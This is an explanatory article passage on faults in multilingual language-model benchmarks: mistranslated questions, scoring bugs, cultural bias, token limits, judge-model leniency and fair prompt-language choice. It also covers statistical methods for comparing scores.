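A score can mislead for reasons that changing the prompt language doesn't fix. A question may be mistranslated, a scoring program may fail to recognize a correct answer, or a test may mostly measure something other than skill in the language. Some of these faults lower scores in languages other than English, and others raise them.

### Mistranslated questions and misread answers

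Besides the German problem about the orange and the watermelon, Peter and colleagues found other errors in MGSM that change the answer. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, while the German version charges that price for every glass after the first. Another problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, and the German version leaves out the "not". A model that correctly solves the German versions as written will be marked wrong on both.

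The marking program can also reject correct answers. One widely used program from Kaggle, a data science website, takes the last number after the local word for "answer" and treats a full stop as a decimal point. French writers may put a full stop between thousands, so the program reads 2.000 (two thousand) as 2. It also rejects answers in Bengali numerals.

Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the marking program separately, which shows how much each fault cost. Scores are in percent:

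| Model and question language | Original test | New marking only | Corrected questions only | Both | English, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Japanese | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 100.0 |

Both faults lowered scores. GPT-5's shortfall fell from 17.6 points to 1.2 in French and disappeared in Japanese. Gemma's shortfall in Japanese fell only from 12.8 points to 6.8.

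If Takase and Honda's marking program had a similar fault, that would help explain why they found an unusually large gain in French from reasoning in English. A model that writes its solution in English will usually write 2,000, which the Kaggle program reads correctly.

The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Peter and colleagues looked for faults mainly in questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and repeated the process or reworded the question if models still failed. This removes unfair questions, but it could also replace a sound translation with an easier one. They also reworded 22 of the 250 English questions, mostly to remove ambiguity.

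Scoring faults also affect reading tests. In *DeepSEA*, models had to copy answers exactly from a passage, but they often wrote Western digits where the passage used Burmese, Khmer, Lao or Thai numerals, so their answers did not match the text.

### American content in translated tests

Even a perfectly translated question can be a poor test for people in another country if it depends on local knowledge. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects that many developers translate to test models in other languages. At least three people reviewed each of 2,850 questions, 50 from every subject, and the reviewers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

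Most of this knowledge was Western. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. East Asian culture accounted for only 3.1% of the culture labels. One set of questions asks for moral judgments by American standards.

Questions about the United States can make a Japanese score too low or too high, depending on what the score is used for. A Japanese question about American law tests whether a model can recall in Japanese something it probably learned in English. Bandarkar and colleagues found that models recall facts less well across scripts, so the Japanese score will probably be lower than the English one. But the same score may overstate how useful the model is in Japan, because the benchmark has questions on American history and very few on Japanese history.

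Singh and colleagues also found that the choice of questions affects how models rank. They ranked 14 models on the whole sample and again on each part of it. On average across languages, the ranking changed in 5.7 places on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. Some of this difference would occur whatever the questions were about, because the culturally sensitive set is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier, and because the other questions make up most of the sample that both rankings are compared with.

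Singh and colleagues released a version of MMLU in 42 languages, 16 of which were translated only by machine. They warn that machine translation can hide what a model can do, especially in low-resource languages. *DeepSEA* raises the opposite concern, that translated questions may favour models trained on a lot of translated text. Such a model could score higher than it would on questions written by native speakers.

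### Token counts and output limits

The same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *DeepSEA* compared several models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Lao takes almost 7 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but 2.3 times as many with Gemini 3 Pro's. Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet, stay close to English with both.

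These differences affect scores when an evaluator limits the length of a model's output. If Lao reasoning takes 7 times as many tokens as English, a 512-token limit fits only as much reasoning as 73 tokens of English. If it takes 2.3 times as many, the limit fits as much as about 223 tokens of English.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) examines what happens when a model runs out of room. If r is the share of answers that the limit cuts off, then:

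accuracy = (1 − r) × (accuracy of finished answers) + r × (accuracy of cut-off answers)

When answers to English GSM8K problems were limited to 512 tokens, 99.0% of finished answers were correct, compared with 31.8% of those cut off. With a limit of 128 tokens, almost none of the cut-off answers were correct.

Suppose these accuracies held in both English and Lao, and the limit cut off 10% of the English answers and 40% of the Lao ones. The model would then score 92.3% in English and 72.1% in Lao, although it reasoned equally well in both. The 10% and 40% are invented, and real accuracies would vary because harder problems tend to need longer answers.

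An output limit can also make an English prompt look better than it is. Reasoning in English usually takes fewer tokens, so a model may score higher only because it finishes more of its answers. An evaluator can check for this by raising the limit until very few answers are cut off in either language. *Mind the Cap* (2026) finds that output limits change the measured gap between languages and recommends testing methods at several limits.

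### Asking about grammar or measuring probabilities

Some tests require a model to explain or report what it knows, which can be harder than using the knowledge. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* compares four ways of testing grammar in 101 languages. All four use minimal pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as:

- Many details remain to be worked out.
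- Many details remains to be worked out.

In probability scoring, the model doesn't answer a question. It assigns a probability to each token of a sentence, given the tokens before it, and the evaluator adds up the logarithms:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the result depends mainly on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "remain" than to "remains" after "Many details".

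The direct method scores the two sentences on their own. Two other methods first add a short cue naming the language, either in English or in the language being tested. The fourth method is ordinary prompting, in which the model must say whether sentence 1 or sentence 2 is grammatically correct. The table shows accuracy (%) for the largest post-trained model tested in each family, averaged over all languages.

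| Model | Direct probability | With English cue | With native cue | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya 3B | 74.6 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 79.7 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 82.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Average | 78.3 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |

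Prompting lowered the average score by 8.7 points compared with direct probability, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama scored 29 points above chance (50%) by direct probability but only 7 points above when prompted, so prompting missed about three quarters of the knowledge that the direct method detected. It missed very little in Qwen3.5.

Gemma 4 did better when asked than when scored directly by probability, so probability scoring can miss knowledge too. The researchers scored post-trained models inside their chat format, where a sentence without a request is unusual. This may have lowered Gemma 4's direct score, which was 85.6% before post-training.

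Prompting missed little grammatical knowledge in low-resource languages because there was little to find. In the languages with the least text, the post-trained Gemma 3 27B scored only 61.7% even when measured by direct probability. A low prompted score in one of these languages therefore probably reflects a weak grasp of grammar.

The paper concludes that native-language prompts bring out knowledge that other methods miss, especially in low-resource languages, but it measures this gain against using no cue. On average, the native-language cue added 2.3 points and the English cue added 1.8, so most of the benefit may come from telling the model which language to expect. The half-point difference between the cues is far smaller than the difference between measuring probabilities and asking the model. These results cover only subject-verb agreement, and the researchers turned off the models'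 reasoning modes.

### Model judges

A program can check answers to multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, but evaluators often use another language model to judge answers to open-ended questions. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that these judges tend to give higher marks in languages with less available text, which would make a model look better in those languages than it is.

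Professionals had translated the questions and answers from English into 22 other languages, so the content was the same in each. Four general-purpose models rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models, which developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning, rated them on a continuous scale. The general-purpose models' average ratings differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-rated languages. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest, and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher average scores to languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (rank correlation −0.81).

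This bias does not benefit every language other than English. When Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, Japanese and English were both among its three lowest-rated languages on both sets of questions. The bias is therefore more likely to inflate a Hindi score than a Japanese one.

Evaluators usually check a judge by testing whether it gives the better of two answers in the same language a higher score. These judges generally did so more than 90% of the time, but the test doesn't show whether a judge gives higher scores in some languages than in others. Adding half a point to every Hindi answer wouldn't change the ranking of the Hindi answers, but it would affect comparisons of average scores across languages and which answers pass a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off at the middle of all the scores, the share of answers that reward models accepted differed by up to 43 percentage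 points between languages.

In one case, the question was why free speech leads to hate speech. The reward model Skywork scored a poor answer, which accepted the question's premise, at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The same cut-off rejected the English version and accepted the Ukrainian one.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges are more lenient when they are less certain about a text. Scores were higher in languages where the answers were harder for the models to predict (rank correlation 0.81). But within a single language, chat answers that were harder to predict tended to get lower scores, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Adjusting for each language's average reduced the differences in acceptance by a mean of 60.9%.

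The language of the judge's instructions also affects how well it grades. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained models to grade answers in English, Spanish and Basque. They either translated everything, including the marking criteria, or translated only the question and answer and left the criteria in English. Judges agreed better with the reference marks when they received the criteria in English. When tested with English criteria, judges that had also trained with them reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference marks, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material.

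GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular mark from 1 to 5, and that intended mark, rather than a human rating, served as the reference. The result is therefore good evidence that English criteria help a judge recover the intended mark, but weaker evidence that they bring the judge's marks closer to those Basque readers would give. The judges also tended to mark slightly too high.

English criteria probably wouldn't remove the bias that Zhou and colleagues found, because their reward models received no written criteria and still scored low-resource languages more generously.

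### Mathematics scores and language ability

A multilingual mathematics test can have perfect translations and marking and still be a poor measure of how well a model handles a language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested three open-weight models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. They ranked the six versions by their scores on MT-AIME24, a translated set of competition problems. They then compared this ranking with one based on scores on an English competition test and another based on ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

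They used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The multilingual and English mathematics rankings had a correlation of 0.94. With six models, this means the rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree at least this well, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

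The correlation between multilingual mathematics scores and user ratings was −0.09. This figure is much less certain, because it comes from six versions of only three models, and with six data points even a true correlation of 0.7 could easily produce it. Comparing versions of the same model is most informative. Long reasoning raised MT-AIME24 scores by more than 20 points, but users rated the reasoning versions about the same as the others or lower.

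User ratings aren't a pure measure of language ability either. People on LMArena rarely need to solve competition problems, so a model can get much better at them without pleasing more users. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that a hard mathematics test in English would be a poor measure of English for the same reason.

A multilingual mathematics score can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of language ability. Better reasoning raises a model's Japanese score even if its Japanese stays the same, while a model with good Japanese but weak mathematics, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 without long reasoning, gets a low score.

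As in Kang and colleagues' experiments, most models already reasoned mainly in English, so an English prompt would change little. On MT-AIME24, gpt-oss-20b reasoned in English 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the question language. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash often reasoned in the question's language instead, but it didn't score better as a result.

Skorobogat and colleagues also classified the mistakes Qwen3 235B made on MT-AIME24 in eleven languages. Most were errors of logic or arithmetic, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. In four other models, misunderstanding the question rarely caused more than a quarter of the mistakes in any language. On INCLUDE, a set of exam questions originally written in many languages, most mistakes were factual errors.

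This finding is compatible with that of Kang and colleagues, who attributed most of the gap between languages to misunderstanding. Skorobogat and colleagues counted every mistake, including those the model would also make in English, while Kang and colleagues explained only the difference between languages. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 problems wrong in English because they are too hard. In Swahili, it gets the same 20 wrong, plus 5 more because it misunderstands them. Misunderstanding then causes a fifth of the Swahili mistakes but the entire gap with English.

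The tests and models also differed. Models make many reasoning errors on competition problems in every language, while a small model makes few mistakes on school mathematics in English, so misreading in other languages is easier to notice.

### Translating a text there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose testing language ability by round-trip translation (into another language and back), which *M-GATE* also uses. A judge compares the final English text with the original, so no human reference translation is needed. Because the judge reads only English, the method also avoids the bias that Zhou and colleagues found.

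Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, contains 200 English texts, including academic abstracts, informal writing and passages with implied meanings. The model translates each text through eight chains of four languages. One chain goes from English to Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian and back to English. The judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. A translation passes if it scores at least 80. The table shows the percentage that passed, with the chains grouped by how much text their languages have:

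| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, with long reasoning | 80.0 | 61.0 | 1.2 |

To compare the method with user ratings, the researchers ran simpler round trips through one language at a time, in seven languages, including Japanese. The rank correlation with LMArena was 0.94 for the same six versions as before. All seven languages have plenty of text, so this comparison doesn't show whether the method predicts user ratings in Swahili or Quechua.

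A good final text also doesn't prove that the translations in between were good. A model could write stiff or impolite Japanese and still recover the English meaning. Skorobogat and colleagues tested 60 more texts containing idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. They also read some of the translations and found that stronger models often carried awkward wording through to the end, where the judge could see it. But both rankings come from round-trip tests, so their agreement can't show that either test detects bad Japanese. Checking that would require Japanese readers to rate the Japanese text.

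The translation chains make it hard to score any one language. A text that passes through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani may lose its meaning at any step, and later steps can make the loss worse. A single-language version would fix this, but it would still test only translation from and into English. It wouldn't show whether a model can solve a problem, recall a local fact or write a good answer to a question first asked in Japanese.

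## Choosing and reporting the prompt language fairly

Even when the translations and marking are sound, the evaluator's choice of prompt language can change which model scores higher. Takase and Honda found that when models reasoned in Japanese about the Japanese MGSM problems, Qwen2.5 32B solved one more problem than Gemma 3 27B (76.0% against 75.6%). When both reasoned in English, Gemma solved 25 more (81.2% against 71.2%).

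### Three positions on the fair score

Some evaluators would give each model the prompt language that suits it best, so Gemma would get 81.2% and Qwen2.5 would get 76.0%. A mathematics benchmark is meant to measure what mathematics a model can do, and the prompt language is the evaluator's choice rather than part of the problem. If one line of English raises a Japanese score by several points, a test without that line understates the model's mathematical ability. A developer could easily add the same line to a product.

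Poelman and de Lhoneux would write prompts only in the language being tested, because people increasingly talk to models directly and should be able to do so in their own language. Their main example of mixing languages is the evaluation of MaLa-500, a version of Llama 2 with further training in more than 500 languages. Its developers tested it on classifying news sentences by topic in 205 languages and put every sentence into the same English template, "The topic of the news … is …". One prompt contained a Turkish sentence about hotels where the rich and famous stayed, and the correct ending was the English word "entertainment".

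Poelman and de Lhoneux call a prompt that combines English with another language a mixed prompt. Bilingual people often switch languages in conversation, but hardly anyone would write this way. English works rather like a programming language in these prompts, though they think the resemblance is misleading. A programming keyword would work just as well if it were *mientras* instead of *while*, but small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answers.

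A prompt that combines English instructions with a question in another language tests several skills at once. AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages, has English instructions that contain a grammatical mistake. When the question is in Amharic, the model has to follow the English instructions despite the mistake, switch to the Ge'ez script, and know the answer.

One defense of English prompts is that doing a task well is a legitimate aim in itself, as *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models* acknowledges. A company that sorts Turkish news by topic needs the right labels, and its system might not work at all without some English in the prompt. Poelman and de Lhoneux respond that users would then have to write English and get used to mixing it with their own language. That is a problem for someone typing into a chatbot, but not for the news company, because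 its developers write the English once and its readers never see it.

Their charge of imprecision also applies to prompts in a single language. A prompt entirely in Amharic tests both whether the model can follow Amharic instructions and whether it knows the exam material. Their case is strongest when a benchmark claims to measure how well a model understands a language, since following instructions is part of understanding it. To test translation from German, for example, they suggest asking in Dutch what a German phrase means, as a Dutch speaker would.

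The language of the instructions alone may matter little. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), which combined results from three models and three benchmarks, found that native-language system prompts (the general directions that come before a question) did slightly better than English ones. With English prompts, accuracy also varied more between languages. The paper calls the loss in accuracy marginal and notes that a single English prompt saves work. The language the model reasons in usually matters more, both for the score and for users who want to check its reasoning.

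An evaluator can also report both scores, because they measure different things. Gemma's 75.6% is the relevant score for a buyer whose users will read the working in Japanese, and its 81.2% is the relevant one for a buyer who needs only the answers. Reporting both is best for a public benchmark, because its readers have different purposes, and it requires only a second run of the test. But leaderboards usually rank models by one number, so the publisher should choose the main score before seeing the results. If the benchmark is meant to show how well models serve Japanese speakers, the main score should come from prompts and reasoning in Japanese.

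### What developers and benchmarks disclose

Published scores often leave out the prompt language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU across 42 languages and 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The model ran at its highest effort setting, without tools or a customized system prompt. The Global MMLU score comes from one run and the MILU score from five.

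The card's multilingual results do not specify the language of the instructions or the reasoning, and they include no scores for individual languages. An average of 94.0% could mean about 94% in every language, or 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the remaining one. According to the card, the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

Publishing the test code is one way to disclose the exact prompt. OpenAI released its simple-evals library, which includes MGSM, to be transparent about the accuracy figures it publishes with its models. Other evaluators reuse its prompts. For example, *P-MMEval* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, took its prompt for MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU, from that library. It also compared English instructions, instructions in the tested language, and English instructions with worked examples in the tested language. In *DeepSEA*, Google researchers also disclosed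 that the main scores come from prompts that request reasoning in the question's language.

Tests with the same name can use different prompts. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, part of a UK government library of evaluations, offers two ways to run MMMLU. One uses a simple-evals-style prompt with no examples. The other, recommended for base models, puts five examples in English before each question. Leaving the examples in English could change some models' scores a lot, as it did for PaLM on MGSM.

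Even a published template may not show which language the instructions are in. The documentation for EvalScope, an open-source testing tool, gives an English template for MMMLU, but its sample Arabic question comes with Arabic instructions. It also gives an English template for MGSM, so a reader would need to see a complete Japanese prompt to know the language of its instructions.

### A test procedure

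Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, set out a detailed plan for separating the effects of different languages on a model's performance. They have not yet reported any results, so the plan is useful as a design rather than as evidence. A fair test of prompt language could borrow much of it:

1. **Use the same problems in every language.** Zhu and Wang plan to generate 240 problems from structured descriptions, such as a set of tasks and their deadlines, and to write each one directly in eight languages, including Japanese and Swahili. Two qualified reviewers will check each template. An evaluator using an existing benchmark should first correct its translations.
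2. **Vary the question, instruction and reasoning languages separately.** If two of them change together, the evaluator can't tell which one changed the score.
3. **Keep self-translation and supplied translation apart.** Only self-translation tests how well the model reads the original.
4. **Give every condition the same room to answer.** Zhu and Wang set three limits on the length of the reasoning and reserve separate space for the answer, so long reasoning can't use up the answer's space.
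5. **Check which language the model used.** Keep all the answers in the analysis, including those in the wrong language.
6. **Compare the conditions problem by problem.** Report the uncertainty of each difference as well as that of each score.

For Japanese, the conditions would be:

| Question | Instructions | Reasoning | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | Japanese | Performance entirely in Japanese |
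| Japanese | English | Japanese | Effect of changing only the instructions |
| Japanese | Japanese | English | Effect of changing only the reasoning |
| Japanese | English | English | Effect of changing both |
| The model's own English translation | English | English | Self-translation |
| Another system's English translation | English | English | Supplied translation |
| English original | English | Japanese | Reasoning in Japanese without having to read it |
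| English original | English | English | English baseline |

With MGSM's 250 problems, this comes to 2,000 answers for each model. Zhu and Wang's plan is much larger, at 47,520 runs. It combines seven languages with English to give 22 pairings of question and reasoning language, and tests three models at three reasoning limits.

Because the same token limit allows less text in some languages than in others, the evaluator should repeat the test at several limits. If the gap between the Swahili and English scores narrows as the limit rises, the limit was causing at least part of the gap.

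### Checking which language the model used

A model that ignores the requested language can get a misleadingly good score. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight models PolyMath problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the question's language. They separated each model's reasoning from its final answer and ran language detection on both. Thinking-language consistency is the share of problems on which the reasoning is in the requested language:

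thinking-language consistency = (problems with reasoning in the requested language) ÷ (all problems)

Answer-language consistency is the same measure applied to the final answer. The table shows, in percentages, how the results of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed as difficulty rose from school mathematics (low) to high-school and university mathematics (medium).

| Language | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, medium | Thinking-language consistency, low | Thinking-language consistency, medium |
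|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5 | 50.9 | 97.9 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 22.9 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 11.7 |
| Swahili | 4.5 | 35.7 | 89.9 | 1.9 |

The model's accuracy in Swahili was eight times as high on harder mathematics as on easier mathematics, more likely because it stopped reasoning in Swahili than because it is better at harder problems. The two levels contain different problems, so this isn't a controlled test of the reasoning language, but harder problems would normally lower the score.

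The language of the final answer needs to be checked separately from the language of the reasoning. Qwen3 30B never reasoned in Arabic when told to, yet even on the hardest problems it gave at least 90% of its final answers in the requested language, for each of the eight languages. The DeepSeek model did much worse. When Shafique and Marchisio let it choose its reasoning language but asked for the answer in the question's language, it gave fewer than 90% of its answers to the hardest problems in the correct language for six of the eight languages.

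Discarding answers with reasoning in the wrong language would bias the score. Suppose a model asked to reason in Swahili does so on 100 easy problems and solves 90, then switches to English on 150 hard ones and solves 75. It solved 66% of all the problems, but discarding the answers with English reasoning would raise its score to 90% by removing the hard problems. Zhu and Wang therefore plan to count every answer under the language they requested, whichever language the model used. They will also count empty and unfinished answers as failures.

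In this example, the evaluator should report the 66% together with the 40% of problems on which the model reasoned in Swahili. The 66% measures what happens when someone asks for Swahili reasoning, which may be all a buyer needs to know, but it doesn't measure how well the model reasons in Swahili. To measure that, an evaluator can start the model's reasoning with a Swahili sentence. Qi and colleagues found that this method made models reason in the requested language more often but lowered their accuracy.

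### Comparing prompts problem by problem

Suppose a model solves 74% of 250 Japanese problems when it reasons in Japanese and 80% when it reasons in English. If these scores came from two separate sets of problems, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to 13 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

But both scores come from the same problems, and most problems will have the same result either way. Only the problems that the model solves in one language and not the other contribute to the difference. If q is the share of such problems, d is the difference in accuracy and n is the number of problems, then:

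standard error of the difference = √((q − d²) ÷ n)

Suppose the model solves 30 problems only in English and 15 only in Japanese. Then q is 45 ÷ 250, or 0.18, and d is 0.06. The standard error is about 2.7 points, and the interval now runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the same scores are reasonable evidence that English helps.

If several languages are compared against the same English score, and that score is high by chance, every gap will look too large. An evaluator can allow for this when calculating the uncertainty of the average gap by resampling whole problems, keeping all language versions of each problem together.

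### Choosing a prompt without inflating its score

Reporting the best of several prompts introduces an upward bias. Suppose a model's true accuracy on Japanese problems is 80% with each of three prompts. On 250 problems, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the three scores will differ by chance, and an evaluator who reports the highest will usually report a lucky one. If the errors are independent:

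expected overstatement = κ × standard error

Here κ is the average of the largest of several random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For three draws it is about 0.85, so the best score will average about 82.1%, or 2.1 points too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, which would make the best score here average 2.6 and 4.5 points too high.

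In practice, the errors are rarely independent because all the prompts are tested on the same problems. An unusually easy set raises all three scores together without changing which prompt scores highest. If half of the variance is shared, the expected overstatement falls from 2.1 points to 1.5. Averaging over languages doesn't reduce it further, because an evaluator who picks the best of three prompts separately for each of ten languages inflates all ten scores, and their average is too high by the same amount.

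Hu and Tang measured much larger errors when models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. With 16 problems for choosing between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate problems. With 256 problems, close to the size of MGSM, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These searches involved many more candidates than a choice between three prompts.

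The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the aim is to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the score, not to stop the model from learning the test, since trying different prompts doesn't change the model.

An evaluator could use 50 MGSM problems to choose a prompt and the other 200 to score it. At 80% accuracy, this raises the standard error of the final score only from 2.5 to 2.8 points. The evaluator may not find the best prompt, because 50 problems are too few to distinguish prompts that differ by a few points. The reported score will still be an unbiased estimate for the prompt chosen. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that repeats the split many times. On one set of mathematics questions, the method's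 average error stayed below a tenth of a point.

English needs the same prompt search as the other languages. Suppose the true scores are 83% in English and 80% in Japanese. If the evaluator tries three equally good prompts in Japanese and reports the best score, but tries only one in English, selection alone shrinks the expected gap from 3 points to about 1. The gap can instead widen when a team refines a prompt on English questions and then translates it into Japanese.

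### A test of choosing the language mode

In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested whether a system can choose between languages at inference time. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B multiple-choice questions in the tested language, in English, or in both, always with English instructions.

Mitra and Agrawal also tested two methods of choosing the prompt language. RouteGate starts with the tested language and adds the English text if the model's confidence is low, or if the predictions from some of its earlier layers confidently disagree with its final answer. SeqGate identifies groups of languages in which the model tends to be confidently wrong. For those groups, it has the model reason in the tested language, then in English, and then reconcile the results. They tuned RouteGate's thresholds on a separate development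 set, which is necessary for a fair selection.

The table shows accuracy (%) on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. The high-resource group is English, French, Spanish and Hindi; the middle group is Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili; and the low-resource group is Urdu and Yoruba.

| Model and language group | Tested language | English | Both | RouteGate | SeqGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, high | 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
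| Llama, middle | 68.9 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Llama, low | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3, high | 80.3 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 83.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3, middle | 66.3 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3, low | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 71.1 | 83.6 |

No fixed choice worked best throughout. Mitra and Agrawal emphasize SeqGate's gains in the low-resource group, where it beat using only the tested language by 25.1 points for Llama and 37.7 for Qwen3. But for Qwen3, using English text did slightly better than SeqGate in the low-resource group, and far better than both SeqGate and the tested language alone in the middle group.

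A fair comparison would set each method against the best fixed choice, though picking the highest of three test scores inflates that choice's score. With Qwen3, English's 1.8-point lead over SeqGate in the low-resource group therefore means little, but its 17-point lead over RouteGate in the middle group is too large to explain this way.

The results were different on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a harder set of exam questions. SeqGate beat the best fixed choice in all three groups for Qwen3, by 2.0 to 6.8 points, but for Llama it did so only in the low-resource group, by 0.4 points. RouteGate never beat the best fixed choice on this test, but it made Llama's confidence a better guide to its accuracy on both tests, which would help determine which answers a person should check.

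On Belebele, Llama scored 81.8% with English text in the high-resource language group but 44.3% in the low-resource group. This is puzzling because a Yoruba question is the same as its French counterpart if all the text is in English. The averages may include prompts that were only partly in English. Some answers were also blank or invalid, so format problems may partly explain Llama's low scores.

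These experiments used English translations supplied by the benchmark. A service for Yoruba speakers would have to produce its own translations, and Mitra and Agrawal did not count the cost or delay of doing so.
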